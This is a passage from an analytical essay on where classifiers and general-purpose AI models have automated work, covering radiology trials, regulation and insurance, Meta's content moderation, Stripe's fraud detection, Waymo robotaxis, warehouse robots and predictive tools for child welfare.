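Models often do worse at hospitals that did not supply their training data, an example of distribution shift. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points. Hospitals use different scanners and record data differently, so a model may learn features specific to its training hospitals along with signs of the disease. Developers also tend to train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which are the cases doctors already find easiest. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they make bright streaks.

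Approval does not guarantee that a model will work at hospitals where it wasn't tested. Among the models that reported their number of test sites in 2024, 38% had used data from only one hospital. A careful buyer must therefore test the product on its own patients and perhaps retrain it, one of the costs the MIT studies tried to estimate.

### Permission and insurance

The FDA requires the maker of software that assists a doctor to show that it performs as well as existing tools. The maker of software that works alone must also show that it will reject any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual machine or is of a kind the software can't handle. The extra requirement makes sense because a hidden fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

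IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few systems to meet this standard. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with this damage, needs two photographs of a set resolution, and refers the patient to a specialist if the image quality is too low. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that an autonomous system for this task had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 people with diabetes.

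Insurance can block a system even after approval. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could produce many claims at once. Policies now often cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley offers a clause called an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR gets around this by compensating clinics for harm caused by the software's errors, as long as the clinics followed the label. Other vendors could do the same if they trusted their products enough, so insurance seems to me to be a cost for vendors rather than a permanent obstacle.

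### How much of the job is reading?

Many articles say that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. The figure comes from a study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012. These radiologists spent the rest of the day on work that included supervising examinations, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing procedures.

Radiologists spent 36.4% of the day reading scans, but a reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the day's total includes meals and personal time, as well as teaching and procedures that many radiologists don't do. Talking to colleagues took up 17.8% of the day. If the job consisted only of reading scans and discussing them, reading would make up 36.4/(36.4 + 17.8), or 67%. The share can't be much higher, because radiologists also choose the right scan and supervise it. For a typical radiologist, the true share is probably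 between 36.4% and 67%.

Even the lower figure does little to explain why employment hasn't fallen. If software did all the reading and nothing else changed, a department of 100 radiologists would need only 64. The other duties explain why a hospital still needs some radiologists, but there must be other reasons why their number hasn't fallen.

### More scans

One possible cause is that people buy more scans when reading gets cheaper or faster. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General, radiologists became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, scans per insured American rose by 60%. Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs, and describes this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource.

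The figures support this less clearly than they seem to. If every type of scan had become 60% more common, a hospital with Vancouver's productivity gains would have needed 26% more radiologist time for X-rays (1.60/1.27) but 19% less for CT (1.60/1.98). The number of CT scans had to almost double to keep the same people busy. It may well have done so, but not only because reading became faster. Demand would have risen anyway, because older people have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population and emergency doctors order scans partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

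More scanning protects radiologists' jobs only as long as a radiologist has to read each scan. If software could clear normal scans on its own, a hospital could double its scanning and need radiologists only for the abnormal scans.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that a classifier can replace radiologists' labour comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

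In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Sánchez reports workload and detection results from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
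| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | |

Interval cancers are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due (or within two years of the last one). They tend to be aggressive, so screening should leave few of them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers with AI support compared with 93 without. The difference could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its main aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

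The higher detection rate also needs careful interpretation. Readers using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have become apparent within two years. Some of the women with these cancers will benefit from early treatment, but others may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them. Finding such cancers also raises the measured sensitivity. The trial did not measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

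The reduction in labour is much harder to dispute. Readings per woman fell from two to about 1.12, which implies that roughly 12% of the mammograms had a second reader, not counting the meetings in which radiologists discuss difficult cases. Unlike the software of the 1990s, which added marks for radiologists to check, Transpara reduced the number of readings. But MASAI's rule required a person to read every mammogram, so the reduction could never exceed 50%. Adopting the same rule would not reduce readings in a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States.

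Transpara is about as narrow as a medical classifier can be, so this saving did not require breadth. Breadth may not add much accuracy either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares Transpara with other programs on data from Norway's screening service. Four programs had nearly the same AUC, between 0.921 and 0.928. AUC is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the disease than to one without it. The study suggests that stand-alone accuracy may have reached a plateau. Some cancers may leave no visible trace on a mammogram, which would limit any model's accuracy.

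### Reading with nobody checking

Saving more than half of the readings requires letting software clear some women without a radiologist. In a study of 30,724 Norwegian breast scans, researchers estimated that sending only the high-risk ones to radiologists would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Yao and Chae (2026) discuss the result in a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. The Norwegian study used past scans, so it doesn't show how radiologists would behave if they knew that every scan they saw had been rated high-risk.

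Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that in September the company Vara received a certificate, covering 32 European countries, that lets its software report normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reviewing them. The certificate does not show how many clinics will use the software this way.

England is being more cautious. In November 2026 it launched EDITH, a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The trial tests whether AI can replace the second mammogram reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). Radiologists' professional body welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more staff.

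Some American hospital executives want to adopt AI faster. At a panel in March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said his hospitals could immediately replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if the rules allowed it. Under his plan, AI would read mammograms first and radiologists would check the abnormal ones. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that two other chief executives supported the idea. One of them, David Lubarsky, said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his system's software is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

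That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because breast cancer is rare among the women screened. Screening and follow-up in MASAI's double-reading group found about 68 cancers per 10,000 women, so a program that cleared every woman would have been wrong only about 68 times in 10,000. Lubarsky's figure of 3 is still far below that. It is also far below the 18 interval cancers per 10,000 women that followed double reading in Sweden, so I suspect his figure leaves out cancers that appear later. His patients may also have had a lower initial risk.

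Radiologists were furious, and Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, said that reading by AI alone would immediately cause harm and death. MASAI didn't test this claim, because a person read every mammogram in the trial. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, made a more useful objection, reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Radiology labour is less than 1% of his department's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing every radiologist wouldn't close its projected $1.2 billion deficit. This is a good argument against expecting AI to rescue a hospital's finances, but 1% of that budget is $92 million, and an administrator might still want to save some of it.

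Everyone in this argument has an interest in the outcome, including Seth, a radiologist who works for an AI company. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, he says he thinks autonomous reading will very likely become viable. He objects to it for now because, if a hospital removes the radiologist, nobody is clearly responsible for a mistake. Vendors sell their software as an aid and disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis.

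### One model for 146 findings

In September 2026, *Science* published a model that addresses the need for a separate model for each finding. Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, built it with a hospital of Zhejiang University and other institutions. The developers' summary, *RADAR*, says they trained it on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and that it covers 146 findings in 18 parts of the body. They didn't have to label the scans by hand, because the model learned from reports that radiologists had already written.

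An abdominal scan contains hundreds of images and mostly healthy tissue, so a model that matches a whole scan with a whole report easily overlooks a small tumour. RADAR first separates the organs, then learns to match each one with the report's sentences about it. To check for a finding, it measures whether the organ's image is closer to a description that includes the finding or to one that doesn't. It works much like CLIP and is a discriminative model, though far broader than most. It is a foundation model for one kind of scan and can't do the rest of a radiologist's job.

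Across 39,160 examinations, RADAR's average AUC was 0.913. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), describes a test on 300 patients in which the model did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists. With the model's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%. A senior doctor at the Zhejiang hospital needs 20 to 30 minutes for such a scan, so the model could save seven or eight minutes, though it is uncertain whether it would save that much on a normal working day. An older study of 27 mammogram readers found essentially no link between their accuracy on a test set and their accuracy on real patients.

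RADAR also performed well in other settings, with an average AUC of about 0.895 at eight outside centres and 0.904 on 27,267 emergency scans, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), another Chinese report. The same article says DAMO wanted a general model because the separate models it had built for several cancers each took two or three years. At two years each, one team would need 292 years to cover 146 findings.

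Even with a high average AUC, a model is still far from accurate enough to read scans alone. If the scores of scans with and without a finding form two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.913, a threshold that catches 90% of cases would also flag 26% of the scans without the finding. A stricter threshold that flags only 1% of those scans would catch just 34% of cases. Even at that stricter threshold, checking for 146 findings would produce an average of about 1.5 false alarms per healthy patient. RADAR does better than its average on some findings, but checking for more findings gives a model more chances to make an error.

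Detecting an abnormality is also easier than working out what it is. *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi et al., 2026) tested RADAR on 517 patients with liver tumours. As released, RADAR identified which of four tumour types a patient had in 54.4% of cases, and it labelled 31% of the malignant tumours as haemangiomas, which are harmless growths of blood vessels. A hospital that relied on these classifications could delay treatment for cancer.

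This was partly because RADAR scores each finding separately and was not trained to choose between them. Yamagishi and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a logistic regression on its features, using scans from four stages of the contrast injection instead of one. Accuracy rose to 79.9%, and the new classifier labelled only 5 of the 421 malignant tumours as haemangiomas. RADAR's features already contained most of the information, and a small specialised classifier was enough to extract it.

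The small classifier had the familiar problem of losing accuracy at a new hospital. On 82 patients from another hospital, where only one stage was available, its accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 72.0% for RADAR as released. Its mistakes were safer, though, because it called none of the 47 malignant tumours harmless, while RADAR called eight of them harmless. Adjusting the classifier to the new hospital raised its accuracy to 76.8%, but it then called six of the malignant tumours harmless. With so few patients, the differences in accuracy are uncertain.

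Covering many findings therefore removes most, but not all, of the first barrier. One system can now look for far more findings than a collection of separate models could, and other companies are building similarly broad systems. DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which the FDA cleared in September, uses a foundation model to find several kinds of abnormality (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Neuro-VL covers a similarly broad range of findings on brain scans, where it beat GPT-5.4. But radiologists also have to decide which of several similar diseases a patient has, and RADAR needed a separate classifier to do that well.

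DAMO has built both specialised and general models and expects both kinds to survive, with specialised models offering precision and general ones offering coverage. Its pancreatic cancer model, PANDA, looks for the disease on plain CT scans, where radiologists can barely see it. In a check on 20,530 people, it found 31 lesions that doctors had missed. These findings are valuable, but they give doctors more patients to investigate without taking away any of their existing work.

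### What a better model would change

Poor coverage is mainly a limitation of narrow models, and so, in part, is their inability to take over radiologists' other duties. A tumour detector cannot write to a patient's doctor or question an unsuitable request for a scan. A general-purpose model might do some of this, though doctors would still have to perform procedures on patients. In June 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to Aidoc software that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up review but does not permit sale.

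Any model can lose accuracy at a new hospital. Broad training data seems to help, since RADAR's accuracy dropped only slightly at outside centres, but each hospital still has to check. Approval and insurance are also obstacles for every system, and breadth may be a disadvantage here, because it is easier to prove that a program can detect cases it can't handle reliably when it answers one question about one kind of image. IDx-DR and Vara's software are both narrow, and both are allowed to work without a doctor reading the image.

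The case for always keeping a doctor involved may also weaken. Sánchez describes a randomised trial on written cases in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One trial on written cases is weak evidence about reading scans, and in other studies in the review, doctors followed wrong advice from AI. But if AI alone performs better than a doctor using it, hospitals will have a reason to ask for rules like the ones Katz wants.

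The number of radiologists is a slow and unreliable sign of change, because a shortage can hide much automation. A better measure is radiologist hours per 1,000 scans in ordinary hospitals, together with missed disease. If those hours fell by half over a few years and patients did no worse, AI would be replacing radiologists' labour even if rising demand kept them all employed. Falling real pay and fewer training places while scans increased would show that demand was no longer offsetting the labour saved. Before then, insurers would probably agree to cover reports that no doctor had signed.

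## Where classifiers have automated work outside medicine

In some sectors outside medicine, companies act on a classifier's output without the human check that is usual in radiology. Facebook's software deletes most spam without a moderator's review, payment companies decline cards in a fraction of a second, and robotaxis drive with no one at the wheel. Specialised models did most of this work first, so these sectors are also a good place to see whether general-purpose models are now taking it over.

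### Content moderation

Facebook's classifiers estimate how likely a post, photo, comment or account is to break a particular rule, such as the ban on nudity. Depending on the estimate, the software removes the item, shows it to fewer people, leaves it alone or sends it to a human reviewer. Reviewers record which rule each item broke, and their records become training data. Before launching a new model, Facebook's owner, Meta, runs it without letting it act and has people check what it would have done.

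European law requires Meta to publish how many of its removals are automated. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the European Union in the first half of 2025, not counting advertisements and goods for sale. Software made 19.3 million of those removals, or 81%, but the share varied widely from rule to rule.

| Rule broken | Items removed | Removed automatically |
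|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Restricted goods, such as drugs | 1.6 million | 71% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

Spam accounts for almost half of the total, and without it the automatic share falls to 66%. A naked body looks much the same whoever posts the picture, but the words "I'm going to kill you" can be a threat or a joke between friends.

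Even the 81% overstates what classifiers do, because Meta's automation also includes limits on how fast an account can post and software that recognises copies of material Meta has already banned. Matching copies requires no new judgement about the material. By contrast, people reviewed all of the roughly 654,000 notices in which users alleged that something was illegal, except for duplicates, which received the decision made on the first notice.

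Meta's mistakes are harder to count than its removals. Users complained about 2.25 million removals in those six months, and Meta restored 786,000 items after complaints, a ratio of 35%. The ratio was 55% for nudity, 27% for spam and only 12% for hateful conduct. Automation alone does not explain these differences, because software made nearly all of the nudity removals but an even larger share of the spam removals. The ratio probably also depends on which users complain.

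Meta also publishes how often it later reverses automatic removals. The rate was about 6% for Romanian and Slovenian, 11% for English, 21% for Spanish and 23% for Italian. These rates leave out every wrongly removed post that Meta never restored, so they don't show which classifiers are most accurate. But they suggest that a single global average would hide large differences between languages.

Two of Meta's global figures for enforcement mistakes differ widely because they use different denominators. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which was hundreds of billions of items in a quarter. For every 100 billion items, 0.1% would be 100 million wrongful removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the precision of enforcement at about 91% on Facebook, which implies that roughly 9% of enforcement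 actions were mistaken. The second figure is more relevant to someone whose post has been removed.

### Language models take the reviewers' share

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its reviewers. The tools are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said that in early tests they caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.

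By the summer, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and the company planned for AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures reported in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) also gives the 50% figure, but its headline applies the 90% to staff instead of tasks. Because the plan covers only some types of content, the share of jobs replaced could be far lower than 90%.

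The 50% and the earlier 81% measure different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Facebook's software finds 1,000 suspicious posts, classifiers settle 800 and people review the other 200. If language models take over half of the human reviews, people are left with 100, while the classifiers still settle 800. The general models have taken over work that classifiers were too crude for, such as judging slang or satire. Meta adapted them to the job by training them partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. It first used Google's Gemini, according to heise online, and then its own Muse Spark.

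Some human moderation work has gone. According to Social Media Today, the number of Meta moderators for the European Union fell 23%, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report. Meta says people will still make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether moderation has improved. Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. It also credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026. But in November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change was a mess. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints that some teams have lost half their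 staff, that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that users find it harder to get wrong decisions corrected.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose people make 900 mistakes in English and 100 in a smaller language, and the new system makes 750 and 120. Total mistakes fall by 13%, but speakers of the smaller language are worse off. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing the test results for each language and rule.

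### Payment fraud

Stripe, which processes online payments for millions of businesses, uses a system called Radar to estimate whether each payment is fraudulent. Stripe's *How we built it* describes an earlier version that took less than 100 milliseconds to decide on each payment and wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments. About one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent.

Many of the positives are false, as in screening for a rare disease. Of a million payments, about 1,000 are fraudulent and the system blocks 999 honest ones, so even if it caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be honest. Shops can accept this because a refused customer can usually try another card, but the same evidence would not be enough for a court to convict someone.

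Radar, Stripe's fraud classifier, replaced much less human work than its volume suggests. Stripe handles about 50,000 payments a minute, and reviewing each one for ten seconds would require more than 8,000 people on duty at all times. No payment company would have hired that many reviewers, so most of Radar's checks would not be done without it.

Stripe has since changed how it builds fraud models. Emily Sands, its head of data and AI, explained the change in *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Engineers used to choose each classifier's features by hand, such as how often a card had appeared in the past hour. Stripe now uses a foundation model, a transformer trained on tens of billions of payments. It converts a payment and the recent history of the card, device and shop into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar patterns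 of payments get similar embeddings. Small classifiers then use the embedding to predict, for example, whether a payment is fraudulent or a dispute is valid.

In detecting fraud, the cardholder's history matters more than the payment itself. Sands gives the example of her own card, whose use in Boston would not be suspicious on its own. But if her phone has just been used to buy something at home in California, and the Boston purchases are unlike anything she normally buys, someone has probably stolen the card number.

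Stripe first applied the model to card testing, in which criminals make small payments to find out which stolen cards still work. The detection rate rose from 59% to 97%. Stripe's launch announcement calls this a 64% improvement for attacks on large businesses, which is the relative increase (97/59 ≈ 1.64). The fall in missed attacks, from 41% to 3%, is more impressive. But neither account gives the rate of false alarms, and a classifier can always catch more fraud by blocking more customers. The older models had already reduced card testing by 80% over two years.

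Part of the difficulty had been a lack of labels. Card networks tell Stripe when a customer disputes a payment, but not which payments are card testing, so Stripe had to invent ways of labelling card testing before it could train even the earlier classifier. A model that learns from unlabelled payments needs fewer labels for each new task. Sands says a new fraud model now takes a weekend to build instead of three months.

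A foundation model for payments only has therefore taken over most of the feature engineering, while classifiers still make the decisions. Stripe uses language models elsewhere, for example to let businesses ask questions about their payment data in plain English, according to Complex Systems' *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe*. One would expect this division, since running a large language model on every payment would be expensive and such models have a poor record on tables of numbers.

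### Fraudsters respond

By 2026 Stripe was using Radar beyond card payments. In a recorded talk, *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, Stripe staff say their models detect 155,000 fraudulent free trials a day with 95% precision. If both figures describe the same decisions, about 7,750 of the trials flagged each day are legitimate.

In the talk, a customer describes where prediction was no longer enough. Cursor, a coding tool, offered generous free trials, and people opened accounts in bulk to resell the computing time. Cursor started asking for a credit card, and later abolished the trials. It also used to waive the charge when a request ended in an error, and users learned to cancel at the last moment, keep the finished code and pay nothing. Cursor solved that problem without a classifier, by ending the refunds.

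Cursor still uses more than 200 Radar rules, and its staff have to check each promotion for ways to abuse it. Old warning signs have also stopped working. Gibberish email addresses used to reveal fraudsters, but generative AI now writes convincing addresses for them. Unlike tumours, fraudsters study the classifier and adapt to it, so people have to keep updating the system for as long as it runs.

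### Driving

Driving is harder to automate because the software has to act in the physical world and a mistake can kill someone. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, originally divided the task into modules. Perception models found and labelled the cars, cyclists and traffic lights around the vehicle, other models predicted how road users would move, and a planner chose a path. Only part of this is classification, and even a perfect pedestrian detector could not plan a left turn across traffic.

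Waymo has gradually replaced the boundaries between modules with learned connections. In 2018 its researchers published ChauffeurNet, a network that took the output of the perception system and learned to drive by imitating people. Copying 30 million examples of good driving wasn't enough, because good drivers seldom show how to recover from a mistake. The researchers had to add artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course, and penalize collisions.

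In 2024 Waymo described EMMA, a research model based on Google's Gemini that went straight from camera images to a planned path. It did well on standard tests, but it could use only a few frames at a time, could not take in laser or radar data and needed a lot of computing power. The system Waymo presented in December 2025 is a compromise. One part combines data from the cameras, lasers and radar for fast reactions. Another, fine-tuned from Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning car on the road when the lane is technically clear. Both feed a shared model that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths, and a separate layer checks those paths. Waymo trains large versions of its models and distils them into smaller ones that can run in the car.

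Waymo's driving system uses general-purpose AI as one component, for its knowledge of rare situations that even a large fleet seldom encounters. The rest of the system still depends on driving data that Waymo collected itself.

In early 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than Waymo estimated for human drivers in the same places. Waymo made this comparison itself, but it has to report its crashes to the federal government, and an earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re also found large reductions in injury claims. The mileage is still too small to draw strong conclusions about deaths, because at the American rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, average drivers would have had only one or two over that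 distance.

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of full automation among these sectors because each ride removes a driver's work, though people still clean and charge the cars and provide remote assistance. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars were programmed to handle dead lights, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked the streets. A company that plans its remote staffing around an average day can therefore run short when all its cars meet the same unfamiliar situation.

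### Warehouse picking

A robot that picks goods from a shelf has to predict where to grip an object so that it neither slips nor breaks. Warehouses handle enough goods to justify developing such robots, and a dropped box of pens costs very little. Yet people still do much of the picking, because a bin may contain a glass jar under a crumpled bag, and a robot that recognises both still has to work out how to get the jar out.

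In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, and said it could handle about 75% of the kinds of item in its warehouses. Workers help it with the rest. The 75% figure doesn't measure speed, so it can't be converted into hours of work saved. If a robot took twice as long as a person and needed help with every fourth item, a warehouse might use it only for the high and low shelves, where reaching for items can strain workers' backs.

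Picking is also moving towards broader models. Covariant, a robotics start-up, trained one model on text, images and records from picking robots at many warehouses, so that experience with one customer's goods could help with another's. Garfinkel described this kind of pooling for language. In 2024 Amazon hired Covariant's founders and licensed its models. Picking robots still matter as a source of data, because a chatbot's training data contains almost nothing about how hard to squeeze a bag of rice.

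### Predictions about people's lives

Some of the worst results come from what Narayanan and Kapoor call predictive AI. *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, collected about 50 uses of it, including decisions about bail, hiring, loans and university students at risk of dropping out. It examined eight in detail and found that the same seven objections applied to each.

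One of the eight is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses when somebody reports that a child may be at risk. It uses the county's records to give the family a score, which helps a call screener decide whether to investigate. The developers had no reliable record of which children suffered abuse, so they trained the model to predict whether the county would remove the child from home within two years.

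One objection to predicting removals is that the label doesn't measure what people care about. The county itself decides whether to remove a child, so a model that predicts removals well may be learning caseworkers' habits. Another objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The county can't tell from a high score whether an investigation, a childminder or help with the rent would do the family most good.

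Critics also question the scores' accuracy. A child's future depends on events that appear in no database, and data from one place or period may not fit another. Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Poor families, for example, use more public services, so the county has more records about them. Technical corrections to the scores don't remove this difference in the records.

The last two objections are about what happens after deployment. People may change their behaviour to get a better score, perhaps by avoiding services that would help them. A fair system must also let people challenge its decisions, and handling those challenges uses some of the staff time the system was supposed to save. Facebook can handle two million complaints in six months because most of them are small. Meta's median time to decide one is less than an hour, but a family's challenge to a child-welfare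 investigation takes far longer.

A defender of these tools can reasonably reply that the alternative is a tired call screener with ten minutes and the same records. Human predictions about strangers' lives are often bad too. Wang and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developers, which seems right where a mistake could break up a family. But each tool still has to be compared with unaided people. To be useful, a model would have to score at least as well as the screeners and inform a useful decision.

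More data or a more general model would not fix the choice of label. Even if a language model read every caseworker's notes and predicted removals more accurately, it would still be predicting the county's own behaviour.

### How many firms use AI

Facebook, Stripe and Waymo are not typical firms. The US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey for 2018 covered about 850,000 firms, and fewer than 6% used any of five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and self-guided vehicles. Those that did accounted for about 18% of employment, so their average size was around three times that of all firms. The survey came four years before ChatGPT, so it mostly measured the use of specialised systems.

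According to a Brookings review of research on AI and jobs, more recent data from the bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey put the share of firms using AI in any capacity at just under one fifth, and fewer use it directly to produce goods or services. The two surveys ask different questions, so their figures don't show that adoption has tripled since 2018. The newer figure also combines uses as different as a factory's inspection camera and an office worker's chatbot, so it can't show which kind of tool explains the growth. General-purpose tools probably explain most of it, because a small firm can subscribe to one without its own data or engineers.

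Surveys of firms also miss much of the automation described in this section, especially where a supplier has built a specialised model into a service. A florist who takes payments through Stripe benefits from a fraud classifier on every sale, but could honestly answer that the shop doesn't use AI. One company's model can serve millions of firms that haven't adopted AI themselves.

Employment data don't yet separate the effects of the two kinds of model either. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared two ratings of American occupations with changes in employment and pay between 2019 and 2024. The older rating, by Frey and Osborne, estimated which jobs computers could take over. The newer one was based on how people used Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose assistant. Occupations at high or moderate risk on the older rating had weaker employment than low-risk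 ones, while those that scored high on the Copilot rating gained jobs and pay overall.

This is weak evidence that specialised automation destroys jobs while general models create them, because the older rating also covers robots and ordinary software, the pandemic fell in the middle of the period, and the general models of 2024 were far weaker than today's. Studies that focus on general-purpose AI also disagree with one another. According to Brookings, one found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations, another found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than elsewhere, and a third found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline before ChatGPT appeared.

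### What the successes have in common

In both moderation and fraud detection, the company makes the same decision millions of times, most mistakes are minor and reversible, software can carry out the decision, and one company holds the data. The MIT cost model would predict automation where volume is this high, since the fixed cost of building the system is spread over more decisions.

| Work | Volume | A typical mistake | Who or what acts | Who holds the data |
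|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing spam | Millions a month | A post disappears until somebody appeals | Software | Meta |
| Blocking card fraud | 50,000 payments a minute | A customer tries another card | Software | Stripe |
| Driving a taxi | Hundreds of thousands of rides a week | A delay, or rarely a serious injury | A car | Waymo |
| Picking goods | Very high | A dropped or damaged item | A robot arm | The warehouse or robot company |
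| Screening child-abuse reports | Low for each county | An unnecessary investigation or a missed danger | Caseworkers | The county, in part |

Owning the data matters partly because it gives the company feedback on its classifier's decisions. When Stripe approves a stolen card, the cardholder usually complains within weeks. Meta gets feedback from appeals. The feedback is incomplete, because Stripe can't observe whether a payment it blocked was honest, but it is fast and plentiful. A radiologist, by contrast, may wait years to learn that a scan showed an early cancer, and a different hospital may make the diagnosis.

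Driving lacks two of the four features, since mistakes can be deadly and the action is physical. Waymo still succeeded, after more than 15 years of work and many billions of dollars. Automation is therefore possible without all four features, but they are a guide to where it is cheap. Firms with less money than Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, should take missing features seriously.

Many other tasks, such as checking expense claims, detecting fake reviews or deciding which insurance claims need no investigation, have all four features. Specialised models already do some of this work, and Stripe's expansion into free trials shows how a company can move from one such task to the next when the customers and data overlap. It is much harder to move into a sector where thousands of small organisations hold the data and each makes the decision only a few times a day.

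General-purpose models reduce the need for labelled data, so Meta can use them to moderate languages for which it never had enough reviewers to label a training set. But they don't make mistakes less harmful. Meta's new support assistant can reset passwords and change account settings on request, typically answering within five seconds. The volume of requests is enormous, the action is digital and Meta holds all the data, but resetting a password for the wrong person hands the account to a thief, which is much worse than deleting a harmless post. Meta is extending the assistant to people locked out of their accounts, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

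## Whether discriminative models gain breadth as they grow

Stripe and Meta collect new labelled decisions every day, and their classifiers get more accurate as the records accumulate. Engineers can predict roughly how much more accurate a classifier will become. It is much harder to predict whether a bigger classifier will also be any good at tasks for which it had no labels.

### The price of a lower error rate

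For many classifiers, the error on new examples of the same task follows a scaling law:

error = a·D^(−b) + c

D is the number of training examples. The constant a sets the height of the curve, b sets its steepness, and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for example because some labels are wrong. If c is zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as many examples, or about ten times as many when b = 0.3.

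Suppose that b is 0.3 and a classifier trained on 10,000 photographs gets 20% of new ones wrong.

| Training photographs | Error if c = 0 | Error if c = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 11.5% |
| 1 million | 5% | 7.3% |
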